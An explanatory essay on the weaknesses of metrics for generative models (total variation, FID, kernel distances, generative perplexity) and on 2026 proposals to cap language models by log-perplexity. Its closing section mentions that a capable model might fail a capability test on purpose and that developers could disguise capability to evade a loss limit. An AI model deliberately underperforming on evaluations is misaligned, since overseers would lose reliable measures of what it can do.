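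In the first experiment, the true distribution was a mixture of several Gaussians in the plane, and the model was a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. With 50 samples, none of the three scores detected the difference, but with 1,000 all of them did. In the second, the true distribution was a 10-dimensional Gaussian, and the model was the same Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation in one dimension. Fewer samples were enough to detect this larger difference.

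They then kept the shift, took 10,000 samples, and raised the number of dimensions from 5 to 1,000. The model's TV from the truth is 0.38 at every dimension, and the best possible classifier is right 69% of the time. As the dimension grew, only the classifier test still detected the shift. Projected onto a random line in 1,000 dimensions, a shift of 1 shrinks to about 0.025 on average, while the projected averages of two samples of 10,000 typically differ by about 0.014 by chance. MMD failed because the kernel's width stayed fixed while the typical distance between points grew. This fits the proofs, which guarantee a small error for MMD in any dimension but allow the MMD itself to be smaller than that error.

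The classifier test gives only a lower bound on TV, and the bound is useless if the classifier is poorly trained. For the mixture of Gaussians, the best possible accuracy is 0.65, but the network reached only 0.5 when it had too few samples or hidden units. A developer could therefore make a generative model look better than it is by training a weak classifier.

In high dimensions the accuracy can be uninformative for the opposite reason. If the model is off by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension, the best accuracy is 65% in 10 dimensions, 89% in 100 and over 99.99% in 1,000. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian and a mixture of 20 Gaussians to pictures of the handwritten digit 1. The mixture's pictures look better, but a classifier distinguished each model's pictures from real ones with an accuracy of 1.0. Both models have a TV of nearly 1 from the real distribution,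 where the Scheffé test's factor-of-3 guarantee is also uninformative.

### Merging ten billion outputs into seven groups

Regol and Coates (2024), in *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening*, tried to make TV practical to measure. They know the true distribution and draw samples from the model. This reverses the usual situation, but the required sample sizes are similar because TV is symmetric. With 10 billion possible outputs, even telling a perfect model from a bad one takes on the order of 100,000 draws, and measuring the distance takes far more.

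The method merges the outputs into a few groups and compares each group's total probability under the model and the truth. This is an IPM whose test functions take the same value on every output in a group, so it can be estimated from samples. With k groups and m draws, the error is at most the larger of √(k/m) and √(2 log(2/δ)/m) with probability 1 − δ. For 7 groups and 100,000 draws, that is 0.0084 at 90% confidence. The method first groups outputs with similar true probabilities, then splits these groups at random until it reaches the desired number, and averages the result over 50 random splittings.

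The experiments introduced errors of known total variation distance in two ways. In one version the errors were spread across the whole range of outputs, and in the other they affected the most likely or the least likely outputs.

| Planted TV | Even errors: merged TV | Even errors: log loss | High/low errors: merged TV | High/low errors: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 22.789 | 0.003 | 22.789 |
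| 0.05 | 0.024 | 22.796 | 0.009 | 22.805 |
| 0.07 | 0.039 | 22.802 | 0.012 | 22.803 |
| 0.10 | 0.050 | 22.810 | 0.015 | 22.811 |

In the last column, the log loss ranks the model at 0.07 ahead of the model at 0.05, and the reversal is statistically significant. Aiyer and colleagues proved that such misranking can occur by any factor, and this case is mild. The merged TV gives the right order in both versions, but in the second it is less than a fifth of the planted error. The gaps in that version are also smaller than the guaranteed error of 0.0084, so the theorem doesn't certify the order.

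Regol and Coates then trained four real models on six-letter sequences over a six-letter alphabet, where only the 720 sequences without a repeated letter can occur. This set is small enough to estimate TV directly. The models' estimated TVs were 0.149, 0.171, 0.183 and 0.281, and their merged distances were 0.052, 0.088, 0.101 and 0.277. Merging preserved the order of the models, but the worst model's merged distance was about five times the best model's, while its TV was less than twice as large. The worst model gave whole groups the wrong total probability, so nearly all its error survived merging. Much of the best model's error consisted of overestimates and underestimates within the same group, which cancelled.

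Such cancellation can also reverse the order, as in the Scheffé test. Regol and Coates say that the random splittings make a reversal less likely but cannot rule it out.

### Winning by copying

A program that replays its training images is obviously defective, even when the true distribution is unknown. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2019) compared such a program with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on CIFAR-10. On held-out images, the copying program had an FID of 5.63 and the GAN 38.6, where lower is better. The copying program also had a better Inception Score, which rates images by how confidently a neural network classifies them and how varied the resulting classes are.

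A score that can detect copying must be hard to estimate, the same trade-off as with Wasserstein-1 (W1). Suppose that m samples from a model are always enough to estimate a score to within ε. Then a program that replays a fixed list of m² outputs from a good model scores within 2ε of the good model itself. When the program draws m outputs from its list, there is about a 61% chance that it picks no entry twice. Such a sample has the same distribution as a fresh sample from the good model, so the same estimate must be within ε of both scores.

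Gulrajani and colleagues trained a neural network from scratch to separate generated images from real ones, and used the result of the training as the distance. They trained it on 25 million generated images. If a generative model has memorised only 50,000 images, each of them appears about 500 times, so a large enough network can learn to recognise them individually.

They trained another GAN on small ImageNet photographs and counted how many real images a program had to memorise to beat the GAN on each score.

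| Score | Generated images used | Memorised images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 50,000 | 32 |
| FID | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Network distance, small network | 25 million | 32,768 |
| Network distance, full network | 25 million | more than 1 million |

On CIFAR-10 with the full network, the GAN scored 12.97, better than the copied training set at 14.62. Two models trained to maximise the likelihood of the data, or a bound on it, scored 16.17 and 18.11, worse than copying. Gulrajani and colleagues suspect that the distance favours GANs because GAN training uses a very similar network.

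The test set can also be too small. An evaluator can generate 25 million images but can't collect 25 million held-out ones, and a network large enough to memorise a generator's outputs can memorise a small test set too, which biases the distance. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 64 GANs and compared their distances from 10,000 test images with their distances from 1.29 million. The two sets of distances were strongly correlated, so the bias had little effect on the ranking of these models. They had all been trained in similar ways, though, and the correlation may not hold across different kinds of model.

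### The sample-size bias of the Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in 2017. The usual network produces 2,048 features, and the score is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the two fitted Gaussians. If the features were independent of one another, this would be

FID = sum over features of (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

The full FID formula also uses the correlations between features, about two million of them, and a finite sample gives a slightly wrong estimate of each. The errors enter as squares, so they add up instead of cancelling. For a perfect model with independent features of variance 1, the expected score is about d²/(4n) for d features and n images. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the perfect model scores about 21 instead of 0. Real Inception features vary less than this, so the actual bias is much smaller.

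The bias grows with the variety of a model's outputs, so it can change how models rank. In the same calculation, a model whose features have standard deviations half a percent too small scores about 0.05 better than the perfect model. Repeated estimates vary by only about 0.02, so the worse model gets the better score in most comparisons. Similarly, the blank image scores better than the true distribution under W1. Matching sample sizes, as *HistoFID* (2026) does for generated pathology images, doesn't remove the part of the bias that depends on the model.

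Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe a 2,048-dimensional example, built by Bińkowski and colleagues in 2018, in which FID with 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions wrongly. They also describe FID∞, a correction that Chong and Forsyth proposed in 2020. FID's bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size, so an evaluator can compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. In the simplest version, the evaluator splits N images into sets of N/3 and 2N/3, doubles the FID of the larger set and subtracts the FID of the smaller, so the 1/n terms cancel.

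Chen, Li and colleagues prove error rates for these methods when the features are exactly Gaussian and the evaluator knows the real distribution. The error of the standard estimate is of order √(d/n) + d²/n, and for FID∞ the second term becomes d³/n². Their estimator, Relative Taylor Debiasing, uses separate batches of samples to estimate and remove many more terms of the bias. Its error is of order √(d/n), and no method can do better in general.

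They tested the theory on Gaussians in 5,000 dimensions with a true distance of 5, using 100,000 samples and 50 trials.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation across trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FID | 37.86 | 0.01 |
| FID∞ | −9.13 | 0.03 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.92 | 0.03 |
| Third-order extrapolation | 4.75 | 0.04 |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | 4.90 | 0.12 |

The standard estimate is more than seven times too large, but it varies so little that repeating the measurement would not reveal the error. FID∞ overcorrects and gives a negative value, although a distance cannot be negative.

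The true FID of real image generators is unknown, so estimates from 300,000 images served as a stand-in. At the usual 50,000 images, the average error was 0.63 for the standard estimate, 0.14 for FID∞ and 0.08 for the new method. The stand-in came from the new method itself, which may have biased the comparison in its favor, but the new method also had the smallest error when the stand-in came from FID∞. With 10,000 images, a second-order extrapolation was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000.

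A corrected FID still depends only on means and covariances. Inception features of standard datasets fail tests for being Gaussian, which *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites as one reason to replace the score. In Bischoff and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, FID needed more than 2,000 images to distinguish a diffusion model's pictures from real ones. It also rated two sets of non-dog photographs as farther apart than a set of dog photographs and a set of non-dog photographs. The three other scores, applied to the same features, ranked these distances correctly.

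### What the replacements miss

The main replacements for FID keep the features but compare them with MMD, whose square has an unbiased estimate. *M3-Score* (2026) tests this on radiology images and reports an average MMD-based score that stayed between 0.0717 and 0.0750 over a twentyfold range of sample sizes. The score was noisier than FID in small samples, typically varying by 6.7% between draws of 100 images, compared with 3.6% for FID.

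An unbiased estimate of a distance can still miss a defect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, tested two kernel distances, KID, which uses a cubic kernel, and KAD, which uses a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between points. They drew two separate samples of features from real images, music and audio, and altered one of them. They either moved every point in the same direction, pulled all points slightly towards the centre, or rotated the cloud of points, which changes the correlations but not the mean or the total variance. They matched the sizes of the changes so that the rotation was at least as large as the shift, measured by Wasserstein distance.

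A distance counted as detecting the change if its value on the original samples was larger than about 95% of the values obtained by shuffling the points between the two samples 500 times. The table gives the number of detections in 20 runs on image features, with 780 points in each sample.

| Planted change | KAD's Gaussian kernel | KID's cubic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 20 | 20 |
| Contraction | 20 | 4 |
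| Rotation | 3 | 3 |

A test with a 5% false alarm rate would give one detection on average even if nothing had changed, so neither kernel detects the rotation reliably. With 10,000 samples on each side, KAD's kernel detected the rotation in every run, while KID's detected it in two of five runs even with 20,000.

Part of the reason is that a wide Gaussian kernel responds mainly to differences in means, and differences in covariance add a much smaller term to MMD². A narrower kernel detected the rotation in music and audio in at least 18 of 20 runs, but on image features the best Gaussian kernel detected it in only 26 of 50. A kernel that adds up the absolute differences in each feature detected it in all 20. Choosing the right kernel for each kind of data required planting the defect first.

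Missing outputs are even harder to detect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of one of ten clusters, choosing the half so that the average barely changed, and every method they tried, including FID, rarely detected the change. Bischoff and colleagues found that a model covering at least 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could score about as well as one covering them all. If the classes are equally common, a model that omits 200 of them has a TV distance of at least 0.2 from the true distribution.

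Other scores are designed to identify the missing part directly. In *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023) weight the real test images as equally as possible while making their weighted average features match the model's average. Images of kinds the model never produces should get weights near zero. To test this, they used CIFAR-10 training images, with up to eight of the ten classes left out, in place of a model's samples. With four classes missing, the Hellinger distance between the recovered class weights and the correct ones was 0.24. A common coverage score, which checks whether each real image has a generated one nearby, gave 0.32, and equal weights for all ten classes would give 0.47.

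One weakness of that coverage score is that a single generated image can cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) instead matches real and generated images within each neighbourhood, so that surplus real images indicate a missing kind of output and surplus generated ones indicate repetition. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) uses separate nearest-neighbour distances for fidelity and coverage, and finds that GANs have poor coverage. But a generator that copies the reference images gets a perfect zero on both distances, so copying must be checked separately.

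### Generative perplexity falls when diversity falls

Diffusion language models begin with masked or random text and revise many positions at once. Computing the exact probability that such a model gives to a text is generally infeasible, so developers can't use held-out perplexity. Most report generative perplexity instead, which rates the model's own texts under a fixed scoring model R. If G is the distribution of the generated texts, all L tokens long, the score is the exponential of 1/L times

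average of −log R(x), over texts x drawn from G = entropy(G) + KL(G ‖ R).

The first term makes the score misleading. In held-out log loss, the corresponding term is the entropy of the true distribution, which cancels in comparisons between models. Here it is the entropy of the model being evaluated, so a model can improve its score by producing less varied text.

In the three-output example from the first section, suppose the scoring model matches the true probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 exactly, and treat each output as one token. A perfect model gets a cross-entropy of 0.898 nats, or a perplexity of 2.45. A program that always produces output 1 gets a better score of −log 0.60 = 0.511 nats, or a perplexity of 1.67, because its zero entropy more than makes up for its KL divergence of 0.511 nats. In general, no model can score better than a program that always produces the scorer's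 most likely text.

Developers know that repetitive text can score well on generative perplexity, so they usually also report the entropy of the words within each text, averaged over texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, by Franca and Tong, shows how to defeat both measures. It presents four text generators that involve no training. One lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and cycles through the list until the text is long enough. Its texts are all identical, but each contains many different words and so passes the entropy check.

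On LM1B, a collection of short news texts, a repeated cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4 (lower is better), compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model. On longer web texts, a cycle of 400 tokens scored 19.6, close to the best trained model's 19.3 and real text's 17.1. Cycles of other lengths scored between 4.73 and 7.14, with word entropies within the range of the trained models. The scoring model can presumably predict each new pass through the list easily after the first. Another generator fills the first half of a text with random common tokens and copies them into the second half. It scored 40.8 on web texts, better than seven of the twelve trained models.

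All four generators did badly on scores that compare whole sets of texts. One such score, MAUVE, compares the features of generated and real texts and equals 1 for a perfect match. It was at most 0.010 for the four generators, while the trained models on web texts ranged from 0.307 to 0.925. Among the trained models, the one with the best generative perplexity had the worst average rank over six of these scores, and its texts were unusually similar to one another.

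Subtracting the entropy of G is not a practical fix, because nobody can estimate that entropy from a benchmark's sample. If all 1,024 generated texts differ, the simple estimate is log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write thousands of texts or trillions. The same problem prevents a useful upper limit on KL. Even with a known entropy and a perfect scorer, the result would be KL(G ‖ truth), which barely penalises missing outputs. The program that always produces output 1 has a KL of 0.511 in this direction and an infinite KL in the direction that held-out perplexity uses, KL(truth ‖ G). Franca and Tong also tried dividing by a measure of variety at each position in the text, and the copying generator then beat every trained diffusion model.

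A weaker version of the problem affects any judge that rates one text at a time. The average rating can't exceed the rating of the best text, so a program that always outputs that text gets the highest possible average. Three of the four language models that Franca and Tong used as judges ranked the untrained generators last, because those generators produced nonsense. But a program that repeated one good essay would still be rated highly, so Franca and Tong recommend reporting measures of diversity alongside such ratings.

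### From a simulated truth to real data

Planted defects are useful to an evaluator only if real models have similar ones. In seven pairs of real models and reference data, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that the five strongest directions held 40 to 87% of the squared difference between the covariances. They therefore also planted changes confined to a few directions. On image features, with 780 samples, KAD's kernel detected a rotation within the top two directions in only 5 of 50 runs.

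A simulated distribution also leaves out much of what makes real data difficult. In the test with ten billion outputs, Regol and Coates made the likeliest output only four times as probable as the least likely, so their distribution has no long tail of rare outputs like those that make KL fail. Their log loss results are therefore probably milder than what an evaluator would see with text. Bischoff and colleagues' Gaussians have the same limitation. If a score misses a defect in such a simple setting, there is little reason to trust it on real data, but a score that catches the defect may still fail on real data.

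Regol and Coates suggest training a generative model on real data, drawing a dataset from it, and treating that dataset as the entire support of the true distribution, with probabilities proportional to those the trained model gives. The evaluator then knows the true distribution exactly, and it has some of the structure of real data. But they warn that the result favours models built like the one that produced the data, and that the method cannot evaluate that model itself. The new distribution is also a fixed library, like the one in the proof that no sample certifies a low TV. A model that had learned the original distribution perfectly could be at a TV of nearly 1 from the new one, while a program that copied the library would match it almost perfectly.

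## Measurements on real language models: perplexity and capability

The true distribution of human text or code is unknown, so researchers can't check whether perplexity ranks real language models by their distance from it. Instead, they check whether perplexity tracks capability, meaning how well a model does at tasks such as answering questions or writing working programs.

A model can be further from the true distribution and still be more capable. Suppose that 30% of the solutions people write to a hard programming problem are correct. A model identical to the true distribution solves the problem 30% of the time. A model that always solves it is more useful, but its total variation (TV) from the true distribution is at least 0.70, because TV is at least the difference in how often the two produce correct solutions. But a model that solves the problem 2% of the time will probably improve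 by moving closer to the true distribution.

Developers train language models in two stages that correspond roughly to these two kinds of improvement. Pretraining produces a base model by lowering the log loss on a huge collection of text and code. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards the model for outputs that succeed at tasks, whether or not people would have written them.

### Tokens that the average hides

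Perplexity can fail to reflect a capability even when predicting the text well requires it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, studied how well models use information from much earlier in a long document. Few tokens depend on such information, so averaging over all tokens obscures how well the model predicts them.

For example, suppose 100 tokens of a 32,000-token report repeat names and figures from the opening pages. Model A uses the opening pages to predict these tokens and gives each a probability of 0.9, while model B fails to use them and gives each 0.01. B's log loss is then 4.5 nats higher on each of the 100 tokens, or 450 nats in all. If B's loss is only 0.02 nats lower on each of the other 31,900 tokens, the difference there is 638 nats, so B has the lower log loss overall.

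The corrected score, LongPPL, averages only over key tokens. To find them, an evaluator model computes each token's log-probability twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the most recent part. A token is key if the longer context raises its log-probability by more than a set amount and the token is also reasonably probable given that context. The second condition excludes tokens that go from nearly impossible to very unlikely. In the example, model A's perplexity on the key tokens is 1.1 and model B's is 100.

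LongPPL had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on tests of long-document understanding, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relationship. Ordinary perplexity predicted accuracy much less well. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a loss that gives key tokens more weight, and the models then did better on these tests.

With this correction, LongPPL no longer measures closeness to the true distribution, because whether a token counts depends on which token came next. Suppose that after some long passage the true distribution gives "Tuesday" a probability of 60% and splits the rest among many words that are each too improbable to be key. LongPPL then counts this position only when the next word is "Tuesday", so a model that gives "Tuesday" a probability of 1 scores better than the true distribution.

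### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using log-perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what a language model can do comes from training a good compressor on a very large amount of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because an ideal code uses −log₂ q(x) bits to store a text x to which the model assigns probability q(x), so a model with lower log loss can compress the same text into a smaller file.

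He also published OpenAI's own measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the measurements cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5 and use a fixed held-out test set from OpenAI's codebase. The main figures, which are approximate, are listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

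| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

We can't tell from these numbers how close any of the models is to the true distribution, because the entropy of OpenAI's code is unknown. If it were 0.60 nats per token, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of GPT-4's KL divergence, but if it were 0.30, the same step would have removed only about a quarter.

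We also cannot tell from a model's log-perplexity which capabilities it has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The expectation for log-perplexities of 0.68–0.70 is extrapolated from what happened at higher values.

There is older evidence that the level of the loss matters. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same pretraining loss performed the same on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. Pretraining loss may still not be the best predictor of a model's abilities, even at the end of pretraining.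 Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. This extrapolated better than the earlier method of predicting the loss first and then the accuracy from the loss.

Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, doesn't lower its perplexity. A model that solves far more problems by reasoning at length can therefore have the same log-perplexity as one that answers at once. OpenAI also acknowledges, as Mowshowitz notes, that the held-out set is small. If it had 400 independent files, and the difference between two models' losses had a standard deviation of 0.2 nats per token across files, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.01. That is negligible compared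 with the gap of 0.15 between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model, but it is nearly half the decline of about 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain fitted to the period from 2022 to early 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage of 100 tokens is 100 nats, its loss is 1.0 nats per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 80 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.25 nats per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead avoids the problem.

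### Two accelerations that do not coincide

In February 2026 OpenAI's loss began falling at about 0.156 nats per token a year, seven times the earlier rate. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about a year at the new rate and would have taken nearly seven at the earlier one. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

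METR found no upturn at about that time in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine results on many benchmarks into one number. If loss determined capability, both should have turned upward. Earlier, capability sped up while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and large-scale RL arrived. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

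Techkoll reports, as a hypothesis, an explanation that researchers at METR suggested on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Scores on a benchmark that lets a model write thousands of tokens of working depend on this skill, while log-perplexity measures only how well the model predicts a given next token. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly at using extra tokens for a while, then mostly at next-token prediction.

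gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane account of the break in the loss itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. On this reading the steep decline is partly a catch-up and might not last.

These comparisons also limit what a correlation across OpenAI's models can show. Loss fell and benchmark scores rose over the same years, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. The correlation is also imprecise because there are few models. A correlation of −0.9 across 13 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.97 to −0.69, and models from one developer are not independent because they share data and methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still correlates with perceived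 performance. He is describing the broad trend, which can be real and still be a poor guide to how two particular models with similar losses compare.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As he describes Pachocki's proposal, each developer would accept the same series of limits, set partly by loss, and would pass a limit only after showing that it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan sees three drawbacks in basing such a limit on loss.

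Pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. A reasoning model made by applying RL to an existing base model has, by definition, the pretraining loss of that base model. Kaplan compares OpenAI's models on loss and on a composite capability score. The scores for o1 and GPT-4.5 come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also gives scores for GPT-4o and o3.

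| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Log loss misranks capability here because the loss is for the base model and the score is for the model after RL. The misrankings of TV in the proofs have a different cause, since both numbers there describe the same distribution.

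Computing the loss of the finished model instead would not fix this. RL is meant to move a model away from the distribution of human text, so the model's loss on that text may well rise as it becomes more capable, as with the program that always solves the problem.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could very easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more RL, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards, and he cites evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

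The end of Anthropic's loss curve also gives Pachocki some support. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. METR reads the shapes as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

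### Capability at a fixed perplexity

Capability can rise while loss stays almost the same, as it did from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, but these examples don't establish how much of the usual progress happens that way. Vladimir Ivanov estimated that share on 30 November 2026 for open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters and compute the log-perplexity of their base versions on data of their choice.

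Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He collected text from after the date at which every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. There were nine datasets in three groups (web text, code and miscellaneous), and he adjusted the log-perplexities so that they didn't depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted

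ECI score = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date of the finished model.

He wanted to estimate the coefficient c, the expected difference in score between two models released a year apart whose base models are equally good. He found 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models.

He compared 6.9 with the trend in the best scores of open-weight reasoning models, which he estimated at 13.3 points a year using Epoch AI's method. The ratio is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress of open-weight models would have happened without any improvement in log-perplexity.

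If this carried over to the leading developers, which Ivanov calls "far from given", a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because the estimate comes from a period in which developers could also improve their base models. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power from pretraining to RL, which would probably speed up progress at fixed perplexity. But some open-weight developers train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of their gain at fixed perplexity may come from other developers' pretraining. A cap on every developer would reduce that part of the gain.

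Including the release date in the formula improves on a plain correlation because it separates the effect of perplexity from everything else that improved over the same 18 months. But those other improvements include both RL and any gains in the base models that log-perplexity doesn't capture, so c doesn't estimate the effect of RL alone. Perplexity also tends to fall with time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the release date with only 19 models. Ivanov found that simple changes to the method hardly changed the result. More drastic ones, such as using models from a single developer, changed it more, though it stayed within their wider margins of error.

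Perplexities on the three groups of data were strongly correlated, and the headline figure was about the same whichever group he used. This weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for open-weight models.

### Real models and the pairs in the proofs

Ivanov's data also bear on how much the impossibility proofs matter in practice. The proof that log loss fails as a measure of TV uses two models. One is perfect except that it almost never writes contracts, and this gap alone decides the ranking. If such gaps were common among real models, rankings on web text and on code would often disagree. Among these 19 models they mostly agree, although agreement is weaker on individual datasets.

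Training makes such gaps rare. A model that gives each contract e^(−600) times the right probability incurs 600 extra nats of loss on every contract in its training data, and training corrects so large an error early on. Two models trained to lower the same loss on similar data will therefore seldom differ in the way the proof requires. No held-out sample guarantees this, because it depends on how people build the models.

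Training protects much less against the opposite defect. The other model in that pair produces impossible documents half the time, which raises its log loss by only 0.69 nats per document. For documents of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0007 nats per token, a two-hundredth of the gap between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model and too small to see in any of the published curves. Benchmarks might also miss the defect, because a prompt of real text steers such a mixture towards its good half. To find it, an evaluator would have to generate documents without a prompt and look at them.

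### When the score becomes a limit

All of this assumes that developers want a low loss. If a limit required the measured loss to stay above some value, a developer would want the most capable model that met the limit, and so would have a reason to look for the pairs of models that training normally avoids.

Ivanov notes in a footnote that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be arbitrarily capable. A developer can also raise perplexity more subtly. Suppose the limit is 0.76 and a model's log-perplexity is 0.72 before any manipulation. The developer picks a token that makes up one in a thousand tokens of the test code and has an easy substitute, such as another way of writing the same blank space. Dividing the model's probability for that token by e⁴⁰ adds 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 nats to the average loss, which brings it to 0.76. The model now writes the substitute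 instead, and its programs run as before.

A floor under the token probabilities makes the KL ranking reliable and would limit this trick. With a floor of one in ten million, the loss on any token is at most 16.1 nats, so the developer would have to suppress tokens that make up about one in 400 of the test code, which is still easy. But an auditor who checked the loss on each token would notice the spikes.

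Other ways to disguise a model's capability leave no spikes. For example, a developer could use a secret rule to replace every token in the pretraining text with a different one. The model's loss on ordinary text would be terrible, but a short program that applied the rule to the prompt and reversed it on the output would recover the full capability. Log loss is measured on one particular distribution, so it can miss capability that someone could get out of the model with a little extra software. An auditor can undo the disguises they think of, but can't try every possible one.

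A developer can easily fake a high loss, but can't easily get a low loss on text the model has never seen unless the model really predicts well. This matters because a limit relies on high losses being accurate. A scheme like the secret rule would be deliberate fraud that many employees would have to know about, so developers who adopt a limit voluntarily have little reason to attempt it. They are more likely to respond legally, as in Kaplan's third objection, by doing more RL on a base model just above the limit, which the loss doesn't reflect at all.

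Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability score would have placed o3 above GPT-4.5. But a limit on capability has the same weakness, because a developer can train a model to fail a test on purpose, and a capable model might do so on its own. Limits on both loss and capability would be harder to evade, because a developer would have to falsify two kinds of measurement consistently.
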